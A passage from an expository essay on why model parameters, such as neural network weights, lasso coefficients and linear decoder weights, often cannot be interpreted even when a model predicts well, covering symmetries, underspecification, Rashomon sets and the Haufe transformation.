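Neural networks have parameters that even perfect data about inputs and outputs cannot determine. Consider a hidden unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an output weight of 3. It contributes 3·ReLU(2x) to the output. If x is 1, this is 6, and if x is −1, it is 0. A unit that contributes 1·ReLU(6x) gives the same results for these and all other inputs. In general, for any positive number c,

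a·ReLU(wx + b) = (a/c)·ReLU(cwx + cb).

This is called scaling symmetry. It holds because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) when c is positive. The incoming weight of 2 could therefore have been any positive number, as long as the output weight and bias changed to match.

Training still ends with one particular value, but something other than the data selects it, which can be the starting weights or a penalty. For example, if the designer penalises the sum of the squared weights, then among the pairs of weights that give this unit the same output, the pair with the smallest penalty has both weights equal to √6, or about 2.45. Finding 2.45 in the trained network would therefore reflect the penalty as well as the data.

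Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their biases and all their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the network's function unchanged. Because of this permutation symmetry, a layer with n hidden units has n! equivalent orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units and about 10¹⁵⁸ for 100. It therefore makes no sense to compare unit 7 in one training run with unit 7 in another without first matching the units between runs.

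Some properties stay the same under both symmetries. The second unit in Ye's small network contributes −4·ReLU(x − ½), which equals −2·ReLU(2x − 1). Both weights and the bias differ between the two forms, but in each the unit bends the output at x = ½ and lowers the slope by 4.

### Recovering a network from its outputs

These bends make it possible to recover a network from its function. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), Rolnick and Körding consider someone who can only choose a ReLU network's inputs and see its outputs. The network's function consists of flat pieces that meet at boundaries, where some unit switches between zero and a positive activation. With two inputs, the boundary of a unit in the first hidden layer is a straight line, while the boundary of a unit in a later layer bends where it crosses the boundaries of earlier units. The straight lines therefore reveal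 the first layer, and the amount of bending reveals the weights that connect it to the next.

Rolnick and Körding's algorithm searches along random lines through the input space for points where the slope of the output changes. It fits a flat boundary at each point, then checks whether the boundary is still straight far away. They prove that this procedure recovers all the hidden layers' weights and biases, up to scaling and permutation, under two main conditions. The function must change whenever the input crosses a boundary, and the boundaries of any two connected units must meet somewhere. The theorem also excludes a set of networks that random weights would almost never produce.

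They tested the method on small networks, some of them trained to recognise handwritten digits. It recovered the first layer very accurately in networks with two or more hidden layers, and most of the second-layer weights in networks with two. The theory explains why a few second-layer weights were impossible to recover. If one unit is always inactive when the next one is active, a small change to the weight between them has no effect on the output. Random weights can produce such networks with positive probability, so they are not among the rare exceptions that the theorem leaves out.

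Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, prove a related result that requires knowing the function only on some region of inputs. If two networks with the same architecture compute the same function on that region and both satisfy four conditions there, then one is a rescaled and reordered copy of the other. So if a network that satisfies the conditions generated the data, any other network that satisfies them and is not such a copy must have a positive expected loss.

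The first condition is that no unit's incoming weights are a weighted sum of those of other units in its layer. This requires each hidden layer to have no more units than the layer before it. Ye's network violates the condition because it has three hidden units and only one input, and it does in fact have an extra symmetry. Reversing the sign inside every ReLU gives

2·ReLU(−x) − 4·ReLU(½ − x) + 2·ReLU(1 − x),

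which is the same function. At x = 0.25, the original network has only its first unit active, whereas this one has only its second and third, but both output 0.5. Even a claim about which units are active can therefore be arbitrary, in the sense that the function does not determine it. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give a similar example with two inputs. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some networks with wide layers are still identifiable.

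Every unit must also switch somewhere inside the region. The function ReLU(x + a) − a equals x whenever x is at least 1, for any positive a, so data from that range cannot determine a. The third condition is that each switch must affect the output. In ReLU(ReLU(x + a) − 1 − a), the outer ReLU outputs zero around the point where the inner one switches. The result is ReLU(x − 1) for every positive a, so even testing every possible input would not determine a. The last condition ensures that bends from a later layer can be told apart from those from an earlier one. With one unit in each of two hidden layers, a bend at 0 might come from the first layer and a bend at 1 from the second, or the other way round.

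These theorems assume exact knowledge of the function on a whole region, whereas an ordinary training set is finite and usually noisy. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues knew of no global result for deep ReLU networks that needed only finitely many inputs. They also cite a proof that the functions networks compute can get arbitrarily close to zero everywhere while every set of weights that could produce them grows without limit. Two networks can thus have almost the same outputs and very different weights, even after accounting for the symmetries. Both theorems cover only fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and the one by Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also excludes networks with layers that widen.

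### Singular models

The usual formulas for statistical uncertainty assume that the loss has a single best point and rises around it like a bowl. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory for models for which this assumption is false, which he called singular models. Neural networks are typical examples.

Suppose the true function is 6·ReLU(x) and the network has two hidden units. One unit could produce the whole function while the other has an output weight of zero, and the second unit's incoming weight and bias could then be anything. Alternatively, both units could compute ReLU(x), with output weights that sum to 6, such as 2 and 4 or 1 and 5. The best parameter values therefore form several connected families instead of one point, and the loss is not bowl-shaped where the families meet, so a standard error for one weight means little.

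A flat loss around the best value makes a parameter harder to estimate, even when that value is unique. In the model y = w²x with a true w of 0, the squared error grows as w⁴ instead of w². Halving the uncertainty in w then takes about 16 times as much data, instead of the usual four.

Watanabe's main addition was a way to measure how much of the parameter space gives nearly the best loss, and how quickly this portion shrinks as the standard gets stricter. A number λ, called the learning coefficient, describes this rate. For an ordinary model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but for a singular model it is often lower. Watanabe proved that if the model can represent the truth and its predictions are averaged over all plausible parameter values, the expected excess loss with n examples is about λ/n. A large network can therefore predict as well as a much smaller model when many of its weights can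 vary without affecting the predictions. This freedom makes individual weights hard to interpret, but it also makes the network less prone to overfitting than you would expect from its number of parameters.

### Fixed combinations and misleading precision

Data may determine a combination of parameters even when they do not determine each parameter separately. The enzyme data determined V/K but not V or K. Apgar and colleagues give a similar example in which the rates at which two molecules bind and separate may both be very uncertain while their ratio is well known. In a ReLU network, rescaling a unit does not change the product of its incoming and output weights or the location of the bend it causes. A claim about the world should therefore refer to a combination that the data determine. A claim about the model can use the actual weights, but it should hold after the units are rescaled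 or reordered. Even knowing every weight does not guarantee a unique explanation of what the weights do together.

Data can determine a parameter well even when the parameter describes nothing real. Identifiability is defined under the model's assumptions, and if those are wrong, unlimited data will usually still lead to a definite value. In the thermometer example, more readings would make the estimate of the slope more precise, but the slope would still not measure an effect on the room.

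White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, found this problem in the 48-parameter growth-factor model. Apgar and colleagues had assumed that the model was correct when they simulated their five experiments. White and colleagues instead generated the data from a more detailed 70-parameter model, which replaced a simplified formula for each reaction with the underlying steps. They chose the reaction rates so that the simplified formula should have been off by no more than 10% for any single reaction. If the 48-parameter model had been adequate, its squared error over the 7,000 data points, measured in units of the noise, would have been about 7,000, but it was never below 96,000.

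The fit to the new experiments still left the parameters with uncertainties of less than 40%, whereas the original experiments had left some uncertain by a factor of a million. The model had predicted well after the original fit, but its predictions were now useless because the error bars covered almost the whole range of possible outcomes.

White and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on how irradiated intestinal cells repair their DNA. A model with six parameters fitted the first 19 experiments reasonably well but left the parameters very uncertain. The researchers then ran more experiments, chosen to determine the parameters better. With all 35 experiments, the estimated error in the model itself rose from 0.76 to 2.0 times the measurement noise. Fitting the model to data simulated from it could not have revealed this error, because the simulated cells would have repaired their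 DNA exactly as the model assumes.

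## What good performance on held-out data says about parameters

People often justify interpreting a model's parameters with an argument like this:

1. The model accurately predicts data that it has never seen.
2. Only a model that has captured the mechanism behind the data could do that.
3. Therefore the model's parameters describe the mechanism.

Held-out data can establish that a model predicts well. The idea that only the right mechanism could produce good predictions is plausible partly because successful predictions have supported many scientific theories. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an orchid that Charles Darwin encountered in 1862, with nectar at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. Darwin reasoned that some insect had to pollinate the orchid, and predicted that Madagascar was home to a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the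 nectar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

Darwin used a flower to predict something very different, a moth that most other theories would not have led anyone to expect. A random split is a much weaker test, because a rule that works on the training examples will usually work on similar held-out ones, whatever the reason it works. Biderman and colleagues therefore treat successful prediction as necessary but not sufficient evidence of understanding.

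A false theory can predict well, as the theory that bad air causes epidemics did. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, points out that smells, stagnant water and poor drainage predicted where disease would strike in the nineteenth century, and that sanitary reforms based on the theory often improved health. A regression of deaths on smells would probably have done well in cross-validation. But sewage both smells and carries microbes, so germ theory predicted much the same pattern. Scientists needed other evidence to distinguish the two theories, such as comparisons of people with different water supplies during cholera outbreaks and experiments with microbes grown in a laboratory.

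*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists three reasons why a model might predict accurately. It may have learned a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or an accidental regularity in the training data. Testing the model on more data from the same distribution may not show which.

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true mechanism and can check a model's parameters against it. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), AI agents investigated simulated worlds with altered laws of physics. In a task about drag, all five completed runs produced good predictions, but only one found the correct exponent. In a task about gravity, four of five runs found the exponent, which was about 2.3 instead of Newton's 2, but only one predicted orbits accurately over a long period. Small errors in the other coefficients may have caused prediction errors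 that grew from orbit to orbit. These ten runs show that a model can predict well with the wrong mechanism and badly with the right one, but they are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Two predictors that nearly coincide

Suppose farmers buy a fertiliser that contains nitrogen and phosphorus in an almost fixed ratio. Let x₁ be the amount of nitrogen on a field and x₂ the amount of phosphorus, both measured from their averages, in units that give x₁ a variance of 1. Because the ratio is almost fixed,

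x₂ = x₁ + d,

where d is a small independent deviation with variance 0.01. Suppose also that only nitrogen affects the yield y:

y = x₁ + e,

where e is noise with variance 1.

One model predicts the yield from nitrogen alone, with coefficients (1, 0) on x₁ and x₂. Its prediction error is e, so its expected squared error is 1.00. Another predicts the yield from phosphorus alone, with coefficients (0, 1). Its prediction error is e − d, so its expected squared error is 1.01.

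To see how many held-out fields it takes to tell these models apart, subtract the nitrogen model's squared error from the phosphorus model's on each field:

(e − d)² − e² = d² − 2ed.

This difference has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.2, so its average over n fields has a standard error of 0.2/√n. The mean is two standard errors from zero when n is (2 × 0.2/0.01)², or 1,600. With 200 held-out fields, the phosphorus model would have the lower average error about a quarter of the time.

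Suppose a farmer wants to add nitrogen without adding phosphorus. The nitrogen model predicts that each extra unit will raise the yield by 1, while the phosphorus model predicts no effect, even though the models' expected errors differ by only 1%.

Both coefficients are identifiable here, because unlimited data would fix them at 1 and 0. With 400 training fields, an ordinary regression on both nutrients would also show that each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.5. An analyst who looks only at the held-out error would not see this uncertainty.

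### Unstable selections

Real data sets often contain many variables that substitute for one another. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, studied 51,808 owner-occupied homes in the 2011 American Housing Survey, with 150 variables describing each home and its location. They predicted the logarithm of each home's value with the lasso, the method Wang and Ji applied to their polynomial. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients. This penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so the lasso seems to select the variables that matter.

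After training on 10,000 homes, the lasso explained 43.3% of the variance among the remaining 41,808, compared with 41.7% for ordinary least squares. It gave the number of dining rooms a coefficient of zero, but this does not by itself show that dining rooms make no difference to the price once the other variables are known.

To test this kind of conclusion, Mullainathan and Spiess divided the homes at random into ten groups of about 5,000 and fitted a lasso to each, using the same penalty so that differences in tuning could not affect the result. Every lasso left out more than half of the variables, but few variables were consistently kept or consistently left out. The models' accuracy was about the same in every group. Mullainathan and Spiess explain that a home's floor area and its number of rooms can replace each other in a prediction, like the two correlated variables in Breiman's hepatitis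 data, so minor differences between samples determine which one the lasso picks.

The penalty also distorts the coefficients that remain. If the lasso drops a variable, the coefficients of correlated variables absorb part of its effect. In the fertiliser example, a model without nitrogen gives phosphorus a coefficient of 0.99, although phosphorus has no effect. Given enough data, the lasso will find the right variables if, roughly, only a few variables matter and the irrelevant ones are at most weakly related to them. Mullainathan and Spiess consider these conditions unrealistic for house prices. They accept that a model that predicts well must have found some structure, but its coefficients do not reliably describe that structure.

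The lasso can still help estimate a parameter the analyst has chosen in advance. *Machine Labor* (Angrist and Frandsen, 2019) re-examines whether attending a private college raises earnings. In its data, graduates of private colleges earned about 23% more than other graduates, or 15% more after adjusting for things like test scores and parents' income. Earlier research had found that this advantage disappears after also accounting for where each student applied and which colleges admitted them. There are many ways to describe these sets of colleges, so Angrist and Frandsen used the lasso to choose among them, once to find variables that predict earnings and once to find variables that predict whether someone attended a private college. They then included all of these variables in an ordinary regression.

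The selected variables changed with the details of the lasso, but the estimated effect of attending a private or elite college stayed close to zero. This is a good reason to trust the estimate more than the list of variables. However, the estimate can be interpreted as causal only if students with the same applications and offers chose between colleges more or less at random. Angrist and Frandsen stress that the lasso cannot make this assumption true.

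### Why tuning for prediction keeps useless variables

*Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (Athey and Imbens, 2019) notes that cross-validation can help decide which variables to include because the goal is predictive power rather than estimating a causal parameter. If the goal is to find the true variables, cross-validation can fail even when no two variables are correlated.

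Suppose an analyst uses leave-one-out cross-validation to decide whether to add a useless predictor to a linear regression with noise variance σ². The predictor always lowers the training error a little, because its coefficient fits some of the noise. In a large sample, the sum of squared errors falls by σ² times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. Leave-one-out cross-validation acts almost like adding a penalty of 2σ² to the sum for each coefficient. The analyst therefore keeps the useless predictor whenever the chi-squared variable exceeds 2, which happens about 16% of the time.

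A larger sample does not change this, because neither the fall in the sum nor the penalty depends on the sample size. With 20 uncorrelated, useless predictors, the analyst will keep about three on average and has only a 3% chance of discarding them all. Keeping them does little harm to the predictions, since their coefficients shrink towards zero as the sample grows, but it matters a great deal to someone who interprets every remaining variable as a cause.

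A selection method is consistent if its probability of choosing exactly the true variables approaches 1 as the sample grows. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, describe results by the statistician Jun Shao on when cross-validation has this property for linear regression. In 1993, Shao proved that leave-one-out and several related methods eventually include all the true variables but continue to include too many others. In 1997, Shao showed that the penalty per coefficient is approximately

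(1 + n/n_t)σ²,

where n is the total number of observations and n_t the number used for training in each split. For leave-one-out, n_t is almost equal to n, which gives the penalty of 2σ². If the analyst trains on half the data and averages over all possible splits, the penalty is 3σ² and the chance of keeping a useless predictor falls to 8%. Training on a tenth of the data gives 11σ² and a chance of about 0.1%. The method is consistent only if the training share shrinks towards zero while the number of training observations continues to grow.

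Using less data for training can help to find the true model, because it makes the harm from a useless predictor easier to detect. Suppose there are 10,000 observations, the noise variance is 1 and a useless predictor has variance 1. If the analyst trains on 9,900 observations, the useless coefficient will typically be about 0.01, which adds 0.0001 to the expected squared error. With 100 held-out observations, the standard error of the estimated increase is about 0.002, so the increase is far too small to detect. If the analyst trains on 100 observations instead, the coefficient will typically be about 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the error. With 9,900 held-out observations, the standard error is again about 0.002, so the increase is easy to detect.

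This does not mean that a small K is best in K-fold cross-validation. Fewer folds also mean fewer splits to average over, which makes the result more random. Arlot and Celisse report a calculation in which the chance of selecting the true model rose with the number of folds but hardly changed beyond ten.

Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that the conflict between finding the true model and predicting well goes beyond cross-validation. In the worst case, any consistent selection method predicts less well than the best methods designed for prediction, and the gap grows with the sample size. A method can reliably discard useless variables only if it requires strong evidence to keep each variable, so it also discards real variables with weak effects that would have improved the predictions.

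The conflict is milder when the methods being compared are flexible and their errors shrink slowly as the sample grows, because the difference between them is then easier to measure. In *Consistency of cross validation for comparing regression procedures* (2007), Yang showed that cross-validation can reliably identify the better of two such methods without using most of the data for evaluation. This result helps in choosing a method but does not give its parameters a meaning.

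Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, proved a similar result for the lasso. They considered an outcome with one real predictor, where all other variables were independent noise. If the number of variables grows with the number of observations, the lasso with the best penalty for prediction becomes almost certain to select the wrong set of variables. Even if the number of variables stays fixed, the chance of including a useless one does not fall to zero.

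This happens because the lasso shrinks real coefficients as well as useless ones. Suppose there are 400 observations, a noise variance of 1, one real predictor with a coefficient of 0.5 and 100 useless predictors. The predictors have variance 1 and are uncorrelated in the sample. Least squares would give the useless predictors coefficients scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount t and stops at zero, so it removes any coefficient within t of zero. But it reduces the real coefficient by t too, which adds about t² to the squared error.

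The best value of t for prediction is about 0.1, which leaves about five of the 100 useless predictors in the model. To have a 95% chance of removing all 100, t would have to be about 0.17, which would roughly double the part of the error that is not noise. With 100 times as many observations, the best t and the scatter of the useless coefficients would both be ten times smaller, so about five useless predictors would still remain in the model.

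Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that a larger penalty can make the lasso consistent, under assumptions that include a limit on how closely irrelevant variables are related to relevant ones. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) describes modified versions of the lasso that correct the shrinkage of large coefficients. These methods help remove variables that don't improve predictions. However, a large weight can be appropriate for a variable unrelated to the outcome if it cancels noise in another variable.

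### Rashomon sets

Breiman called the existence of many different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A Rashomon set makes this idea precise. According to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), the usual definition comes from work by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici in 2019. For a class of models F, it is

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε},

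where L(f) is the expected loss of model f, f* is the best model in the class, and ε is a small margin that the analyst chooses. In practice, analysts estimate the losses from data.

For the fertiliser example, let F contain every linear model with coefficient a on nitrogen and b on phosphorus. The expected squared error is

L = 1 + (1 − a − b)² + 0.01b².

With a margin of 0.01, which is 1% of the best model's error, the Rashomon set contains models with a from about 0 to 2 and b from −1 to 1, while a + b stays between 0.9 and 1.1. Nearly all good models therefore give similar estimates of the effect of adding the usual mixture, but some estimate that phosphorus helps the crop and others that it harms it.

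Researchers can now calculate or approximate the whole Rashomon set for some kinds of model. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists decision trees, risk scores, models that add up a separate curve for each variable, and one type of neural network. An analyst can then report the range of a variable's importance across all the good models, instead of its importance in just one.

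The single best model can rank variables very differently from a larger set of good models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked variables by how much the models' scores worsened when each variable was unavailable. It compared the ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from the best 10,000, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The agreement was 0.71 on a diabetes data set, 0.02 on one called anneal and −0.22 on one called bank. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised these figures to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64. An analyst may therefore get a much more stable ranking without examining thousands of models.

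Agreement across a Rashomon set does not prove that an interpretation is true. If nobody had measured nitrogen, F would contain only models based on phosphorus. With the same margin, every model in the Rashomon set would give phosphorus a coefficient between about 0.9 and 1.1, but the causal interpretation would still be false. McCormick points out more generally that a mechanism, like a parameter, can be unidentifiable, in which case even the best possible predictor leaves it uncertain.

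### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined what this multiplicity means for models in practical use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that predict held-out data about equally well but behave differently elsewhere. This can happen even when the model's form and the training data stay the same.

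Underspecification differs from the case where a misleading shortcut improves accuracy on the data. For example, doctors sometimes draw around suspicious skin lesions in ink, and a network trained on the photographs may learn to associate the ink with cancer. Every accurate network is then likely to have the same flaw. In an underspecified problem, only some accurate networks have a given flaw, and the held-out score does not show which ones.

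D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. One parameter, β, is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease, and another, D, is the average number of days for which they remain infectious. Early in the epidemic, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D.

Data from this period determine the growth rate but not β or D. Infections grow by 0.2 per day on the logarithmic scale both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 1.2 and D = 1. However, 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and only about 1.5% in the second. Testing on held-out early days could not show which forecast is right. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the starting values used in training.

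D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in linear models that predict eye pressure from people's genes. Many genetic variants are almost perfectly correlated, like the nutrients in the fertiliser, so researchers often group them and use only one from each group. They built 1,000 models that used different representatives. All performed about equally well on held-out data from the mainly British population on which they were trained. Their performance varied much more in a non-British population, and a model's rank in one population was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (rank correlation 0.135).

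For neural networks, they repeated training many times, usually changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. After checking that the networks had similar held-out accuracy, they ran stress tests, which measure performance on inputs chosen to reveal particular weaknesses. The table shows three of the results. BiT is a large image classifier, and BERT is a language model.

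| Networks | Result on ordinary held-out data | Result on a stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | 19.7% correct on pixelated images, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 30 BiT image classifiers | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | 46.2% correct on images with altered contrast, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| 100 BERT models that judge how similar two sentences are | Correlation with human judgements from 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation between the model's gender associations for jobs and actual employment from 0.3 to 0.7 |

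Networks with nearly identical held-out accuracy differed greatly in their accuracy on altered images, which is evidence of underspecification. Held-out accuracy was also a poor guide to which image classifiers would do best on those images. The lower average accuracy on altered images is not in itself evidence of underspecification, because those images are harder.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found the same pattern in much larger models. They adapted a speech-recognition model with about two billion parameters to 460 hours of recorded audiobooks six times, starting from identical weights and changing only the random seed. The percentage of words that the models got wrong varied by only 0.04 points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of speech. The model with the best held-out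 score was the worst on Common Voice. In three runs of an eight-billion-parameter model, the ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points.

The seed controlled the order of the training examples and dropout, the random switching-off of units during training. Most of the variation remained when Ginjala and colleagues turned dropout off, so the order of the examples was probably the main cause. There is little reason to interpret a weight as a fact about speech if its value, and the behaviour it helps to produce, depend on the order of the training recordings.

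The seed also affected conclusions about fairness. The error rate for Black speakers, the group for which the models performed worst, varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual 95% confidence interval for a single run was only 1.76 points wide because it accounted for the choice of test recordings but not for randomness in training. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's influence on differences between groups but did not remove it. That influence was larger with 460 hours of clear recordings than with 100, so adding more of the same kind of speech did not help.

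*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines claims in medical imaging that one model outperforms another. If two training runs of the same model with different random seeds can differ in performance by a statistically significant amount, a similar difference between two models is weak evidence that one design is better. The paper's simulations show that researchers need stronger evidence for such claims once they account for the seed.

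### What validation can test

Validation is still useful, partly because it can refute a model. A model with the right mechanism and accurate parameters should predict about as well as the noise allows. If a model's held-out error is much higher than that, something is wrong with the model or its parameter values, but the error does not show which. In the simulated gravity task, for example, most of the models that failed to predict long orbits had the correct exponent.

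Success on held-out data is also enough for many practical purposes. According to *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), checking predictions against outcomes may be enough in situations people have already observed, and the mechanism matters mainly for interventions nobody has tried.

Validation is more informative about mechanisms when the held-out data differ from the training data in a relevant way. D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to do this. Researchers can measure performance separately for different groups, such as people with different skin types. They can test the model on data from a new source, such as a camera that took none of the training images. They can also make a specific change to an input, such as replacing "a man" with "a woman" in a sentence, and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. A model that passes one such test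 may still fail another. In their image experiments, accuracy on one kind of altered image was only weakly related to accuracy on the others.

In the fertiliser example, a new environment could be a region where farmers mix their own fertiliser, so the ratio of phosphorus to nitrogen varies much more. If the deviation d has a variance of 1 there instead of 0.01, the phosphorus model's expected squared error rises to 2, while the nitrogen model's stays at 1. Assuming that d and the noise are normally distributed, separating the two models by two standard errors then takes about 24 held-out fields instead of 1,600.

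Data from the new region would not settle every causal question. Suppose richer farms use more nitrogen and irrigate more, but only the irrigation raises the yield. Nitrogen would still predict the yield in both regions. Assigning nitrogen to fields at random would reveal that it has no effect, because the amount of nitrogen would no longer be related to the farm's wealth. If nitrogen is the cause, such an experiment could also reject the phosphorus model with only 16 fields, because that model's expected squared error is about 3 when nitrogen and phosphorus vary independently by their usual amounts.

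McCormick gives a similar example from Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas. Mendel crossed hybrid plants with round, yellow peas, and the offspring were round and yellow, round and green, wrinkled and yellow, or wrinkled and green in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel explained this ratio by proposing that each parent passes on one of its two copies of each hereditary factor. But the ratio would be the same if two independent coin flips decided shape and colour, with a 3/4 chance of round and a 3/4 chance of yellow, whatever the parents were like. More peas from the same cross could never distinguish these explanations. When a hybrid is crossed with a wrinkled, green plant, however, Mendel's rule gives a ratio of 1:1:1:1, while the coin flips still give 9:3:3:1. A few dozen peas from this cross would usually be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

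McCormick also trained 60 small neural networks on simulated peas from the original cross and used them to predict the second one. Even among the networks with nearly the best held-out loss, the four predicted probabilities differed from the average network's by a total of 0.095. This difference fell to 0.029 when the training data included other crosses, with labels identifying each cross. The improvement is unsurprising because the new data included the second cross, but it supports McCormick's view that the type of data matters more than the amount.

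McCormick accepts that larger data sets can reveal the right mechanism if they include new environments, interventions or better measurements, but not if they only contain more of the same. If scientists instead choose the simplest mechanism that fits, McCormick regards simplicity as an additional assumption, which they should state so that others can test it. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about models of cells. A fit is informative about a mechanism only if the model's form is restrictive enough to rule out competing explanations, and very flexible models rarely meet this condition.

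McCormick thinks that anyone who claims to have discovered a mechanism should either give the assumptions and experiments that single it out or report which other mechanisms would fit the data equally well. McCormick does not ask scientists to rule out every alternative before they use a model, which would be unreasonable. Partial evidence can exclude some mechanisms, put limits on the size of an effect and justify a provisional decision.

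## Well-estimated coefficients that are misread

A coefficient can be misleading even when the data determine it exactly and the model predicts perfectly. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example. Suppose one electrode picks up a brain signal s plus interference n from the patient's heartbeat, while another picks up only the heartbeat:

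x₁ = s + n
x₂ = n.

A researcher wants to recover s from a weighted sum of the two recordings, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. This sum equals w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)n, so it equals s only if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. With enough data, fitting would produce these weights every time, unlike the lasso, whose choices among correlated features of a house can vary. But someone who takes a large weight as evidence of brain activity would conclude that both electrodes record the signal equally strongly, even though x₂ does not contain it. The weight on x₂ is −1 because subtracting the heartbeat from x₁ leaves s.

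Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target on its own, but it improves the prediction because it is related to the noise in another variable. A suppressor can even get the largest weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, x₁ averages 1.5 in one experimental condition and −1.5 in the other, while x₂ averages zero in both. The noise in the two variables is strongly correlated, and the best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. Using x₂ raises the accuracy from about 93% to 99%.

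Whether this matters depends on the purpose. A communication device for a paralysed patient only has to decode brain activity accurately. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where the activity is, and could remove the wrong tissue by relying on the weights.

### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A forward model describes how a signal produces the measurements:

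x = as + ε,

where x is the list of measurements, ε is noise, and the pattern a gives the strength of the signal in each channel. A backward model goes from the measurements to an estimate of the signal:

ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

For the two electrodes, the pattern is (1, 0) and the weights are (1, −1). When the signal is a known experimental condition, neuroscientists usually call the forward model an encoding model and the backward model a decoding model.

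The Haufe transformation converts the weights of a linear backward model into a pattern. It looks for the a that satisfies x = aŝ + ε, where ε is uncorrelated with the decoded signal ŝ. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ removes ε and leaves

Cov(x, ŝ) = a Var(ŝ).

Because ŝ is a weighted sum of the measurements, Cov(x, ŝ) equals Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements. Therefore

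a = Σw / Var(ŝ).

Let s and n be independent with variance 1. Then x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying Σ by the weights (1, −1) gives 2 − 1 = 1 for x₁ and 1 − 1 = 0 for x₂. The decoded signal has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which is correct.

The formula amounts to regressing each measurement on the decoded signal, so it always produces a pattern, but whether that pattern describes the brain depends on how well the decoder works. With the weights (1, −0.5), the decoded signal would be s + 0.5n and the pattern would be (1.2, 0.4), which wrongly places some of the signal in x₂. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest checking the decoder's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. The transformation also relies on the signal adding linearly to the measurements and on having enough data to estimate Σ.

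Even a perfect decoder cannot separate processes that occur together. If the patient's heart beats harder whenever s is high, giving s and n a correlation of 0.5, the pattern becomes (1.5, 0.5). The second electrode's recording is now related to the signal, but the pattern does not show whether that electrode picks up brain activity or only a heartbeat that varies with it.

The pattern shows where the decoded signal appears in the data, while the weights describe how the model uses its inputs. A zero for x₂ in the pattern therefore does not mean that the decoder could do without x₂. The decoder needs x₂ to cancel n, and without it the output would be s + n.

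For a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares to one target, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the target, so a researcher could calculate it one channel at a time without a decoder. The transformation is more useful when the decoder is fitted with a penalty, or when there is no known target and the method has to find the signal.

### How often weights mislead

Haufe and colleagues tested the transformation on 100 simulated data sets with 64 channels, in which a distracting signal was much stronger than the signal of interest. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalizing the weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, while the transformed patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. All the decoders put large weights on a corner of the grid that contained only the distracting signal,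 and these weights were so stable across data sets that they would have passed a significance test.

They also found that the patterns and weights differed in real recordings from electrodes on a person's scalp. A single source of electrical activity in the brain could explain each of five patterns almost perfectly (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98), but it explained the corresponding weights poorly (0.27 to 0.56). This is the result to expect from the physics of the scalp if the patterns describe brain activity and the weights do not.

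Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the original examples had unusually weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes inside the skull of a resting epilepsy patient and divided them into trials of two made-up conditions. They then added an artificial signal to the trials of one condition, varying its strength and the number of electrodes that received it. This gave them data with real noise and a signal whose location they knew.

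A support vector machine and a classifier that groups the weights by electrode both gave weight to electrodes without a signal when the signal was weak, but these false positives disappeared when it was strong. Electrodes without a signal rarely ranked among the ten most important. Testing each electrode separately produced some false positives when the signal was strong.

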